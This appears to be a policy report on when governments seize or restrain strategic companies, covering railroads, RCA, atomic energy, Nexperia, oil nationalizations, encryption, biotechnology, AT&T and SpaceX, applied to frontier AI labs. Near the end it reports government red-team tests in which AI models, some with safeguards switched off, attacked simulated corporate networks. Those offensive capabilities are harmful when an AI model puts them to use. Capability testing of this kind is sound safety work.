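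### The American railroads

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, railroad executives promised to run their separate lines as one national system, but they could not do it. Antitrust law hindered them from pooling traffic and revenue, and regulators had refused most of the rate increases they wanted. Government agencies marked so many shipments as urgent that the label became nearly useless. Loaded freight cars waited at eastern ports for ships, while mines and farms elsewhere had too few empty cars.

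In early December, the Interstate Commerce Commission told Congress that the railroads had to operate as one system, either under their own managers with the legal barriers lifted or under the president. Woodrow Wilson chose presidential control on 26 December and took possession two days later, relying on a wartime clause in an army funding law of August 1916. Harry Truman had no such statute when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

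The railroads' owners kept their shares and received rent, which a law of March 1918 set at each railroad's average net operating income over the three years to June 1917. William McAdoo, who was also Treasury secretary, ran the system, pooled equipment and raised wages and freight rates. The government lost roughly a billion dollars on the arrangement.

The same law required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace treaty. Railroad unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress restored private operation on 1 March 1920. It also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission wider powers over rates, mergers and new securities, so the companies were regulated more tightly than before the war. The fixed rent and the deadline made the return much easier, because the owners still existed and nobody had to work out later what the government had taken.

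### Wireless and atomic energy

The US Navy ran most of the country's wireless stations during the First World War and asked Congress for permanent control of the technology. A House committee shelved the bill in January 1919. That spring, General Electric was negotiating to sell Alexanderson alternators, its most advanced transmitting equipment, to the Marconi companies, whose parent was British. The alternators generated continuous radio waves strong enough to cross the Atlantic reliably. British firms already dominated undersea telegraph cables, and naval officers did not want them to dominate radio as well.

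Rear Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper met General Electric's managers in April and asked them not to sell to Marconi. The company agreed, although Marconi was the obvious large customer. In October it formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over the business of Marconi's American subsidiary. RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20 percent of the stock, required American directors and let a government representative attend board meetings.

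The Navy got what it wanted by asking, after it had failed to get a law. OpenAI's agreement in June 2026 to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners is more like this than like a seizure. But General Electric had more to gain than OpenAI, because it received a new company, RCA, with few American rivals. The Justice Department sued RCA and its main shareholders over their market power in 1930, and General Electric agreed to give up its shares in 1932.

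Atomic energy is a different case because the government kept companies out before a private industry existed. The state owned the wartime bomb project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of its successor. The act allowed only the government to own fissionable material and banned almost all private ownership of the plants that made it. It also barred patents on atomic weapons and treated information about them as secret from the moment someone produced it. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was debating the bill and strengthened support for secrecy.

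Companies still did much of the work. As contractors, General Electric operated the plutonium plant at Hanford and Union Carbide operated the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The state owned the facilities and used the companies' managers and engineers, which was one way to make up for its own shortage of expertise.

Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bombs and Britain was building a nuclear power station, so excluding American companies no longer kept the technology from other countries. President Eisenhower also wanted the United States to lead in civilian reactors. The new act let companies build and own reactors under federal licences, but the government still owned the fuel until 1964. Companies remained cautious until a 1957 law limited their liability for accidents. In terms of Ding and Dafoe's formula, rivalry between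 nations had fallen for civilian reactors but remained high for weapons, and the government loosened its control only over the reactors.

Atomic weapons fit Grogan's claim that governments take charge of the military uses of such technologies. The state's role in civilian nuclear power and radio, by contrast, shrank or became ordinary regulation.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought control of it in 2019. The US government put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist's restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. American officials had already told the Dutch government that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would probably have to leave if the company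 wanted an exemption.

On 30 September the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse company decisions and barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, technology or operations without his consent. He cited serious failures of governance and the risk that Europe would lose the company's production and knowledge. Separately, an Amsterdam court acting on a complaint from Nexperia's European managers suspended Zhang and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent custodian.

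China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The company packaged and tested about 70 percent of its chips at its plant in Dongguan. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda cut production in North America. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese unit began to act as a separate business. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year and China allowed some exports to resume. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

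The court's measures stayed in place after the minister backed down, so Wingtech did not regain control of the company. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia's management. The dispute shows that control of a company depends heavily on where its assets are. A Dutch court could remove the chief executive in a week, but the factory that finished most of the chips was in China, and the Chinese government could stop its exports even sooner.

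### Why companies lose bargaining power after they invest

Wingtech's position resembles the obsolescing bargain, which the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) says this became the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and the governments of the countries where they invest. At first the company has the advantage, because it has money and skills that the country lacks and could take them elsewhere, so the government offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the company has built mines, wells or factories that it cannot move, these become "hostages". The original bargain no longer reflects the two sides' power, so the government demands a new one.

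Shell invested in Sakhalin-2, a huge gas and oil project on the Russian island of Sakhalin. As energy prices rose, a state environmental agency threatened to withdraw the licence, and in December 2006 Shell had to sell a stake of 50 percent plus one share to Gazprom, the state gas company, as VoxEU recounts. FREE Policy Briefs reports that most observers thought the case fit the textbook "hold-up problem", in which a government breaks its promise once a company has committed its money.

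Companies that expect a government takeover can protect themselves by investing later, because the government has a reason to keep the agreement while the company still has spending and tax payments ahead of it. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) compares oil projects that began production between 1974 and 1999. Investment, production and tax payments came two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. The paper also extends the data back to 1960, to include years when a credible military threat made expropriation unfeasible. It uses the change to argue that the risk of seizure caused the delays, which implies that a company's bargaining power depends partly on who would defend it.

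### Evidence from oil nationalizations

Unlike accounts of individual takeovers, statistical studies of oil can show how often governments leave companies alone in similar conditions, because they include the many years without takeovers. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, examined nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, which they summarized for VoxEU, covered 73 expropriations of foreign-owned oil producers up to 2002.

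Governments sometimes seize private oil companies even though they should earn more by taxing them. Private oil companies are usually more efficient than state ones, and a tax that rises with the oil price would capture much of any windfall. But the government is both a party to the tax agreement and its enforcer, so nobody can hold it to its promise. The agreement lasts only while keeping it is worth more to the government than breaking it.

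A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a high price can tip the balance. Suppose an oil field earns 100 a year at the normal price and the government takes 60 of that in tax. If it seizes the field, it gets all of this year's revenue, but a less efficient state company will then yield only 55 a year. Let *p* be this year's price relative to normal, assume later prices return to normal, and count all future years together as worth nine times one normal year. The government compares:

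Keep the agreement: 60*p* + 9 × 60 = 60*p* + 540

Seize the field: 100*p* + 9 × 55 = 100*p* + 495

At the normal price, keeping the agreement is worth 600 to the government and seizure is worth 595, so it leaves the company alone. If the price doubles for a year, keeping the agreement is worth 660 and seizure 695, so the government seizes the company. But if courts and a legislature impose a political penalty of 50 on a government that breaks its word, the value of seizure falls to 645, and the government leaves the company alone even at the doubled price. The example illustrates the study's two predictions, that governments nationalize more often when prices are high and when their institutions are weak.

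To test them, Guriev and colleagues needed to separate unusually high prices from the long-run trend. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, gives the formula that they adapted:

ln *p*ₜ = α ln *p*ₜ₋₁ + β₁ + β₂*t* + β₃*t*² + εₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the oil price in year *t*, and εₜ is the part of it that the previous year's price and a smooth trend do not explain. A large positive εₜ means a price shock. They measured institutions with the Polity IV dataset, which scores countries on democracy and on limits to a leader's power. Their main method was a linear probability model, a regression whose outcome is one if a country nationalizes in a given year and zero otherwise.

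Both predictions held. Expropriation was more likely when the price was above trend and when institutions were weak, with either of the two Polity measures. The results also held with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. This matters because countries such as Venezuela and Norway differ in many ways that a regression cannot measure. The same country was more likely to nationalize when its institutions were weaker.

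In his own study, Mahdavi estimated the size of these effects in 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005, counting a nationalization when a state set up an oil company in which it held a majority. His Bayesian logistic regression combined the data with prior estimates from expert interviews and earlier research. A country's predicted chance of nationalizing in a given year was roughly 1 percent at an average oil price and 4 percent at a price three standard deviations higher. It was 3 percent for a full autocracy and less than 1 percent for a full democracy. Over five years, a 4 percent annual risk adds up to nearly a one in five chance, compared with one in twenty at 1 percent.

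Mahdavi also found that nationalizations come in waves. A country was more likely to nationalize in the year after others had done so, which he attributes to a lower risk of retaliation once another country has gone first. Iran had faced such retaliation, in the form of an oil embargo, after it nationalized the industry in 1951 and took over the Iranian fields of Anglo-Persian's successor. Under Mahdavi's model, that seizure was unlikely because the oil price was low and Iran's ruler faced more checks than most autocrats. He points to fairness as the explanation, since Britain had been taking a larger share of the profits than Iran.

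These are associations in rare events, and Mahdavi says that his design cannot support strong causal claims. He rates the evidence on domestic constraints as weak to modest. The United States is the largest producer in his list of the model's misses. The model gave the country a 10 percent chance of nationalizing oil in 1974, but the country never did so. Washington used price controls during the 1970s, and from 1980 a windfall profits tax let it capture part of the gain without taking over the companies.

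### How AI labs differ from oil wells

An oil field keeps its value when its owner changes. A new state company can hire contractors to run the wells, which Mahdavi notes Brazil, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates have often done. A lab's data centers can't be moved either, and a model's finished weights are easy to copy. But the weights lose value as better models appear, and the researchers who would make the next one can resign. In the worked example, these losses would cut the state's future earnings from 55 to a much lower figure and make seizure a bad deal at almost any price.

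Older research on multinationals supports this. *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* finds that a company's level of technology affects how much of a local business foreigners get to own, but the size of the investment does not appear to play a significant role. If the same is true of AI labs, the hundreds of billions of dollars they have committed to computing would give governments less leverage over them than Vernon's model suggests. However, the finding concerns ownership, and a government that only wants to block a release does not need the lab's researchers to cooperate.

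A government's incentive to seize a company also depends on when the profits arrive. Oil prices rise and fall, so a government may seize a windfall before it disappears. If the doubled price in the example lasted forever, keeping the agreement would be worth 1,200 and seizure 1,190, and the government would again leave the company alone. Investors who valued Anthropic at $2 trillion expect its earnings to grow, which gives a revenue-seeking government a reason to wait and tax those earnings. But if officials come to believe that the next year or two will determine which country dominates, future revenue will count for little, and they will be strongly tempted to act now even if the state would run the lab badly.

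The oil studies also mostly describe governments seizing foreign property. American labs are domestic companies, whose investors vote, donate and sue in the United States. No foreign power would threaten Washington with an embargo for taking over Anthropic, so one of the main deterrents that Mahdavi identifies would be much weaker, but political opposition at home would be stronger. The closest match to the oil cases would be a foreign government taking over an American lab's local subsidiary. That government would probably find, as the Dutch did with Nexperia, that the part it needed most was in another country.

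### Comparing the cases

The fastest interventions used powers that already existed. Wilson used a law passed the previous year, and Karremans used one from 1952, while the Navy needed only General Electric's consent. When ministers had to create a new institution, as in India, control took years and usually followed a second or third crisis. This is a reason to expect that the first strong controls on AI labs will come from existing laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

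Government control was also less permanent than forecasts of a steady increase imply. Governments gave it up most readily when they had taken it to deal with a temporary emergency and the private owners were still waiting to run their companies again. They kept it longest over weapons and territory, which no government wanted to hand to a private company again.

In the table, "first concern" means the earliest official step or warning about the problem that led to control. Choosing that date takes some judgment. For example, the Admiralty had taken an interest in Persian oil several years before 1912, and using that earlier date would make the time to control much longer.

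| Case | Trigger | Degree of control taken | Years from first concern to control | Later returned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East India Company, 1773 | Near-bankruptcy and a request for a loan | Visibility and conditions; Parliament named the top officials | 6 (from 1767) | No; it grew |
| East India Company, 1784 | New debts, wars and a fight over appointments | Direction of government, war and revenue | 17 | No |
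| East India Company, 1858 | Revolt in India | Full transfer of territories and army | 91 | Not to the company |
| Anglo-Persian Oil, 1914 | Navy's change of fuel and a possible merger with Shell | 51 percent ownership, with a limited veto | 2 (from 1912) | Yes, by share sales from 1977 to 1987 |
| US railroads, 1917 | Wartime congestion | Possession and operation, with rent to the owners | Less than 1 | Yes, in 1920, with more regulation |
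| Wireless and RCA, 1919 | Planned sale to a British-owned group | A request to block the sale, then limits on foreign ownership | Less than 1 | Partly; RCA was private from the start |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The atomic bomb and fear of espionage | State ownership of materials and nearly all production plants | 7 (from 1939) | Partly, for civilian use from 1954 |
| Nexperia, 2025 | US restrictions and fear of losing technology to China | Veto over company decisions; a court removed the chief executive | Less than 1 (from December 2024) | Partly; the minister withdrew but the court did not |

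## Strategic technologies that governments left in private hands

A list of takeovers cannot show how often governments leave strategic companies alone. The US government regarded encryption, genetic engineering, the telephone network and commercial spaceflight as matters of national security or public safety, but all four stayed in private hands. In some cases, officials tried for years to get more control before giving up.

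### Leung's model of state, firms and researchers

In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), Jade Leung looked for a common pattern in the politics of what she calls strategic general purpose technologies. These have uses across the economy, great commercial value and a substantial effect on national security. Her model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection against misuse, firms want profit, and researchers (people at universities and nonprofits) want to pursue their research.

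Four things help or hinder each actor: research funding, the ability to innovate, the law and public concern. For example, the state writes the laws that firms and researchers have to work within. Two actors cooperate when their goals align and one has something the other lacks. They come into conflict when their goals clash and at least one can obstruct the other. Leung expects the balance among the actors to change over three phases.

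| Phase | What happens to the technology | What Leung expects of the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergence and promise | Researchers make breakthroughs whose uses are still uncertain | It funds early research that is too risky for private investors |
| Commercialization and proliferation | Startups and private money arrive, the market becomes global and military uses appear | It falls behind firms technically, buys from them and starts to worry about the technology spreading abroad |
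| Consolidation and contestation | A few large firms dominate, and often an accident or a case of misuse alarms the public | It restricts firms and researchers through legislation and export controls, while depending on firms even more |

She expects the state to restrict where the technology goes and to buy what it needs, but not to take over the firms at any stage.

Leung tested the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In her summary, she compares it with each case on 17 features of the three actors, such as whether state research funding becomes less important over time. The model fits in 37 of the 51 comparisons, and aerospace accounts for half of the misses. The score somewhat overstates how well the model fits, because she refined the model while studying the same cases, and some matches, such as firms continuing to seek profit, were always likely.

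Leung attributes most of the model's wrong predictions to three factors it leaves out. The first is whether a technology began as a military or a civilian project. Officials worried about security from the start in aerospace and cryptography, which began in defense, but only later in biotechnology. The second is how much firms need the government's business. Aerospace companies depend on public contracts, which kept the state powerful long after private investment arrived. The third is how exposed firms are to public opinion. Leung had expected public anger to discourage firms from working with the state, but it mainly affected companies with famous consumer brands. Less visible firms cooperated without much trouble.

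### Cryptography

Until the 1970s the US government had a near monopoly on cryptography, the science of coding messages. Most of the country's experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two Stanford researchers, published a method called public-key cryptography that lets strangers communicate securely. Each user publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a secret key for unlocking them. Three researchers at MIT soon built a working version, RSA, which works because two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

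The NSA tried to stop this research from spreading. In 1977 it told the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the work, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over cryptography research. A foundation official, Fred Weingarten, challenged the claim, and the NSA settled for reviewing grant proposals. That summer an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at its next conference might break export law, but the conference went ahead. In 1978 the NSA used secrecy orders to block patents by two civilian inventors, then withdrew both orders after public protests. Researchers later agreed to submit papers for voluntary review, and the NSA reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10 percent of them.

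The NSA had more success with companies. In 1977 the government adopted an IBM algorithm as its Data Encryption Standard (DES), after the agency insisted on cutting the key to 56 bits, less than half its original length. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys an attacker has to try, and 56 bits left about 72 quadrillion. The NSA also had IBM change part of the algorithm's design. This change made DES more resistant to a form of attack that was not yet public knowledge, so only the shorter key weakened the standard. Many people took the design change for sabotage before researchers eventually discovered its effect.

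Export law was the government's strongest tool for controlling encryption. Officials classified encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell strong products abroad, and Leung notes that officials rarely granted one. In the early 1990s, the only products companies could easily export had keys of about 40 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke the DES cipher by trying about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, testing every possible 40-bit key takes about 12 seconds. Many American companies made only an exportable version of each product, so the rules also left people in the United States with weaker encryption.

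The Clinton administration proposed a compromise in April 1993. Telephone makers could install the Clipper chip, which contained a much stronger algorithm than DES, but the government would still be able to decrypt calls. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. During every call, the chip sent an encrypted copy of that call's key. Investigators with legal authorization could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to decrypt the call's key, and listen. The scheme was voluntary, and officials promised easier exports for products that used the chip.

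The Clipper chip had little support. Companies doubted that foreign customers would buy equipment with an American back door, and civil liberties groups feared that the scheme would become compulsory. All but two of the 320 public comments were negative, and even the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission objected. Then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the back door. The chip at the other end checked the data block with a code of only 16 bits, so a user could try random substitutes until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The Justice Department bought 9,000 Clipper devices to start the market, but others bought fewer than 8,000. A second version in 1996, with private companies holding the keys, also failed.

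Meanwhile the export rules were becoming harder to defend. An industry count listed 210 foreign encryption products and 288 American ones. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had spread over the internet since 1991, and prosecutors dropped a three-year investigation of him in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, who had sued as a graduate student for the right to publish his encryption code, won before a federal appeals panel in May 1999. By then more than half the members of the House were sponsoring a bill to allow exports of strong encryption.

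The U.S. government loosened its controls on encryption exports in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and gave the Commerce Department authority over it. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for investigators to recover keys. In January 2000 the department let them export products with keys of any length to most customers outside embargoed countries, after a single technical review.

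This was a defeat for the NSA and the FBI more than for the state as a whole, since much of Congress and several agencies had sided with industry. Leung's model treats the state as one actor, so such divisions are hard to represent in it. The government also retreated only from controlling how encryption was made and sold. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 revealed that the NSA was obtaining user data from large internet companies, and telephone companies were often willing to help. Officials had less reason to fight over encryption products when they could get many of the messages another way.

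### Recombinant DNA

Biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and some worried about creating dangerous microbes. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 140 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines were binding on laboratories with NIH grants but not on private companies.

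That gap led to more than a dozen bills in Congress. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate all such research, including work in industry. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against it, and new experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria in most laboratories were unlikely to survive in people. Kennedy stopped pressing his bill in late 1977, and the other proposals failed the following year.

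The NIH guidelines remained in place, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily. The NIH relaxed them as years passed without an accident. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms, and private investment grew quickly. The White House decided in 1986 that existing agencies could regulate biotechnology products under existing laws on food, drugs, pesticides and plants.

The government found restraint easier in biotechnology because the scientists who gave the early warnings could also write the rules. The restraint was partly temporary because, as Leung describes, Congress tightened control over dangerous organisms and foreign researchers' access to them after the anthrax letters of 2001. The companies remained private, but the government now faced a security threat that the NIH guidelines had not been designed to handle.

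### AT&T and the Pentagon

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and carried much of the military's communications. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, which also worked on defense projects. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general in 1953 that separating the companies would harm the nation's vital interests. AT&T had drafted the letter. The Justice Department settled in 1956 and let AT&T keep Western Electric.

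The department sued again in 1974, in the largest antitrust case in American history up to then, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. The Pentagon sided with AT&T again and analyzed how a breakup would affect national defense. AT&T wanted to use the analysis as evidence. The court held a hearing on whether AT&T had written or helped write this document too, according to the ruling published by vLex.

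Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its antitrust case against AT&T in 1981, but the department's new antitrust chief, William Baxter, refused. Baxter had unusual freedom because his two superiors had recused themselves over conflicts of interest, leaving him to report to the White House, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. He settled with AT&T in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 the company gave up its 22 local operating companies, which became seven regional ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry* (1984). That month the government and the telephone companies opened a joint center to coordinate communications in emergencies.

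The Cairo Review lists military dependence among the events that could push a government toward control of AI labs. Yet the Pentagon defended AT&T's independence for three decades because it depended on the company. Officials had little to gain from replacing managers who gave them what they wanted, and they feared losing the single organization that ran the network. The breakup of the Bell System was drastic, but it was meant to promote competition and left every part in private hands.

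### SpaceX and Starlink

SpaceX is a harder test because the government depends on a company whose controlling owner, Elon Musk, sometimes quarrels with it. The company launches most American military satellites and carries NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. In April 2025 the Pentagon awarded $13.5 billion in launch contracts to SpaceX and two competitors, with SpaceX due to fly the vast majority of the first year's missions (*SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts*, Reuters, reprinted by Fidelity).

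Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gave Musk influence over the war in Ukraine because Ukraine's army relied on it after the Russian invasion of 2022. That September, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The Pentagon responded by contracting with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which it confirmed in June 2023. SpaceX also sells Starshield, a version of the network for governments.

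President Trump and Elon Musk, who had been close allies, fell out publicly in June 2025. Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule that carries astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. In a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about Musk's contracts, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that losing Dragon could seriously threaten the government's ability to bring crew and cargo back from the station.

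On 9 June an official at the General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, asked agencies for "scorecards" showing the value of each SpaceX contract and whether another company could do the work. *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), an Investing.com summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the review as a search for waste. Four people told Reuters that the White House had ordered it to prepare for possible retaliation, with about $22 billion in contracts at stake. Officials concluded that the Defense Department and NASA could not do without most of the contracts, according to Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025). Trump and Musk had reconciled by the autumn.

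Officials were considering whether to buy less from SpaceX, but Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, urged the president to go further and seize the company under the Defense Production Act. Trump did not act on the idea. The government's dependence on SpaceX explains why it kept the contracts, but does not fully explain why it left Musk in charge, since a seizure would have aimed to keep the rockets flying. It probably also mattered that SpaceX was still delivering, that its engineers could quit, and that a takeover would have meant a long court fight with one of the president's largest donors.

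### Leung's predictions for AI

Leung completed her thesis in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. She deliberately made conservative predictions, assuming that AI would follow the pattern of earlier technologies. By December 2026, one of her three predictions had clearly come true and the evidence on the other two was mixed.

Leung expected the US government to use export controls against AI firms and researchers. The government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China from 2022, and in June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*), whereas Leung had expected the controls to be aimed at adversaries. She had also expected more legislation, but the Commerce Department acted through an administrative directive.

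Leung thought such controls would have limited effect on software, as they did with encryption. The comparison is weaker here because Anthropic's customers reach its models through servers that the company can cut off, whereas someone who had downloaded PGP could keep using it whatever the government decided. The June rule therefore worked at once, and its main weakness was that it also hurt customers the government did not want to punish. Her prediction fits open-weight models better, since users keep their own copies.

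Her second prediction was that AI firms would split into those willing to work with the state on defense and those unwilling. She wrote soon after Google, under protest from thousands of employees, decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. She expected less visible contractors to step in, and at least one did. But the famous firms also took part, and by 2026 firms differed mostly over the terms on which they would sell to the military. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons in February 2025. Anthropic also sold to the military, and its dispute with the Pentagon was over limits on use.

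She also predicted that AI researchers would lose influence. The change in Google's policy supports this prediction, as does its firing of about 50 workers in 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with Israel. The strongest counterexample is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, but the employees had used their power to choose their boss, not to stop the company from working with the government. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with her model, which defines researchers as people outside firms, while nearly all of her recent examples are company employees.

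Leung acknowledged that AI could be an exception. She thought firms might become more powerful than any before them, or that rivalry with China might lead the state to coordinate its companies much more tightly.

### Conditions under which governments held back

Four conditions recur in these cases, although only one appears in all of them. The ratings in the table are rough judgments.

| Case | Was the knowledge widely dispersed? | Would control have cost much business? | Was there organized opposition? | Could the state get what it needed without control? |
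| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptography | Yes, through publications and foreign products | Yes, in lost exports | Yes, from companies, researchers and Congress | Partly, through surveillance and suppliers |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, in university laboratories | Little at first, more after 1980 | Yes, mainly from scientists | Mostly, through conditions on grants |
| AT&T | No | Not the main concern | Yes, from AT&T and the Pentagon | Yes, through contracts and cooperation |
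| SpaceX | No | Yes | Little, beyond the owner's own influence | Yes, through contracts |

Adequate access is the only condition at least partly met in every case. It is not always enough, as Britain's purchase of Anglo-Persian Oil showed. Access by contract seems to satisfy a government as long as it trusts the owner to deliver and to keep the company out of foreign hands.

Knowledge of frontier AI is less dispersed than knowledge of encryption was in the 1990s. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. It completed a full attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best closed models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers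 had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap between the versions that customers use may be smaller. The closed models still have stronger hacking abilities that a government could try to keep from others, though that lead probably won't last long.

Controls on AI labs would certainly cost companies a lot of business, but the opposition is less united than the software industry was in the 1990s. Almost all software companies rejected the Clipper chip, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for some government limits in late 2026. The labs also compete to supply the government, which doesn't have as much choice among rocket companies. The government can punish one lab because it can buy from another, which also gives it less need to take one over.

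## How AI companies come to officials' attention

Before a government can decide whether to control a company, someone in authority has to spend time on the question. Senior officials and legislators face far more problems than they have time for, so most problems wait. Political scientists have four well-known accounts of how a problem gets official attention, and each leads to a different forecast for AI labs.

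### Four accounts of political attention

The economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, specialists worry about a problem and the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who feel sure that society can solve it quickly. Their enthusiasm drops as they learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the problem's causes. Another issue takes its place, and the old one gets only occasional bursts of attention. Agencies founded during the enthusiastic phase usually survive, so attention settles at a higher level than before. If AI follows this cycle, concern should peak soon after ChatGPT's release and fall when people realize that strict rules could slow growth or keep useful products from them.

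John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He divided policymaking into three streams that develop mostly independently: problems, which crises and statistics reveal; policy proposals, which specialists may refine for years; and politics, which consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. Major change becomes likely when an advocate attaches a ready proposal to a pressing problem while the people in power want to act. Kingdon called this a policy window, and it usually closes soon. On this account, a frightening AI incident will not produce a law by itself, and if the president opposes regulation, it will produce whatever measure the president can accept.

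Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. They affect a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event changes the agenda most when organized groups are ready to use it. For example, Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later. If Birkland's account holds for AI, attention to AI labs will jump after visible accidents, and advocates who already have a demand prepared will gain the most.

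In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz ask why Congress seems to neglect its duty to supervise federal agencies. They contrast "police patrols", in which legislators routinely inspect an agency's work, with "fire alarms", in which legislators set up rules that help citizens and interest groups spot violations, complain and get a remedy. Legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on matters that bother nobody, while fixing a complaint wins a grateful supporter. The article is about government agencies, but by analogy, it suggests that Washington will not build a large inspectorate for private AI labs and will instead react to people who were harmed or who know what happened inside a lab. Officials will then miss any harm that outsiders cannot see.

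### From ChatGPT to the end of 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums that autumn with executives, researchers and civil society groups.

Legislative activity on AI rose sharply in the same period. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* found 181 AI-related bills in Congress in 2023, up from 88 the year before. Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings around the world rose from 1,247 to 2,175. The 2025 edition found that mentions rose another 21 percent in 2024, though its figures cover 75 countries and are not directly comparable.

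Very little of this activity became federal law. Schumer's bipartisan working group recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up, according to the Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). State legislatures were more active, passing 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023, by Stanford's count.

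One federal agency used compulsion, but only to get information. In January 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sent compulsory orders to the startups OpenAI and Anthropic and to Amazon, Google and Microsoft (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). It wanted to know whether the big companies' investments gave them undue influence over the startups. The inquiry ended with a staff report a year later.

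Downs's cycle only partly fits these years, because attention was still rising in 2024, when it should have begun to fade. Washington's enthusiasm for restricting the labs did fade, however. President Trump revoked Biden's order on safety-test results on his first day in office in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan that July made winning the race against rivals the first priority. This change doesn't show up in bill counts, because a bill to fund AI research counts the same as a bill to license models.

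### The break-in at Hugging Face

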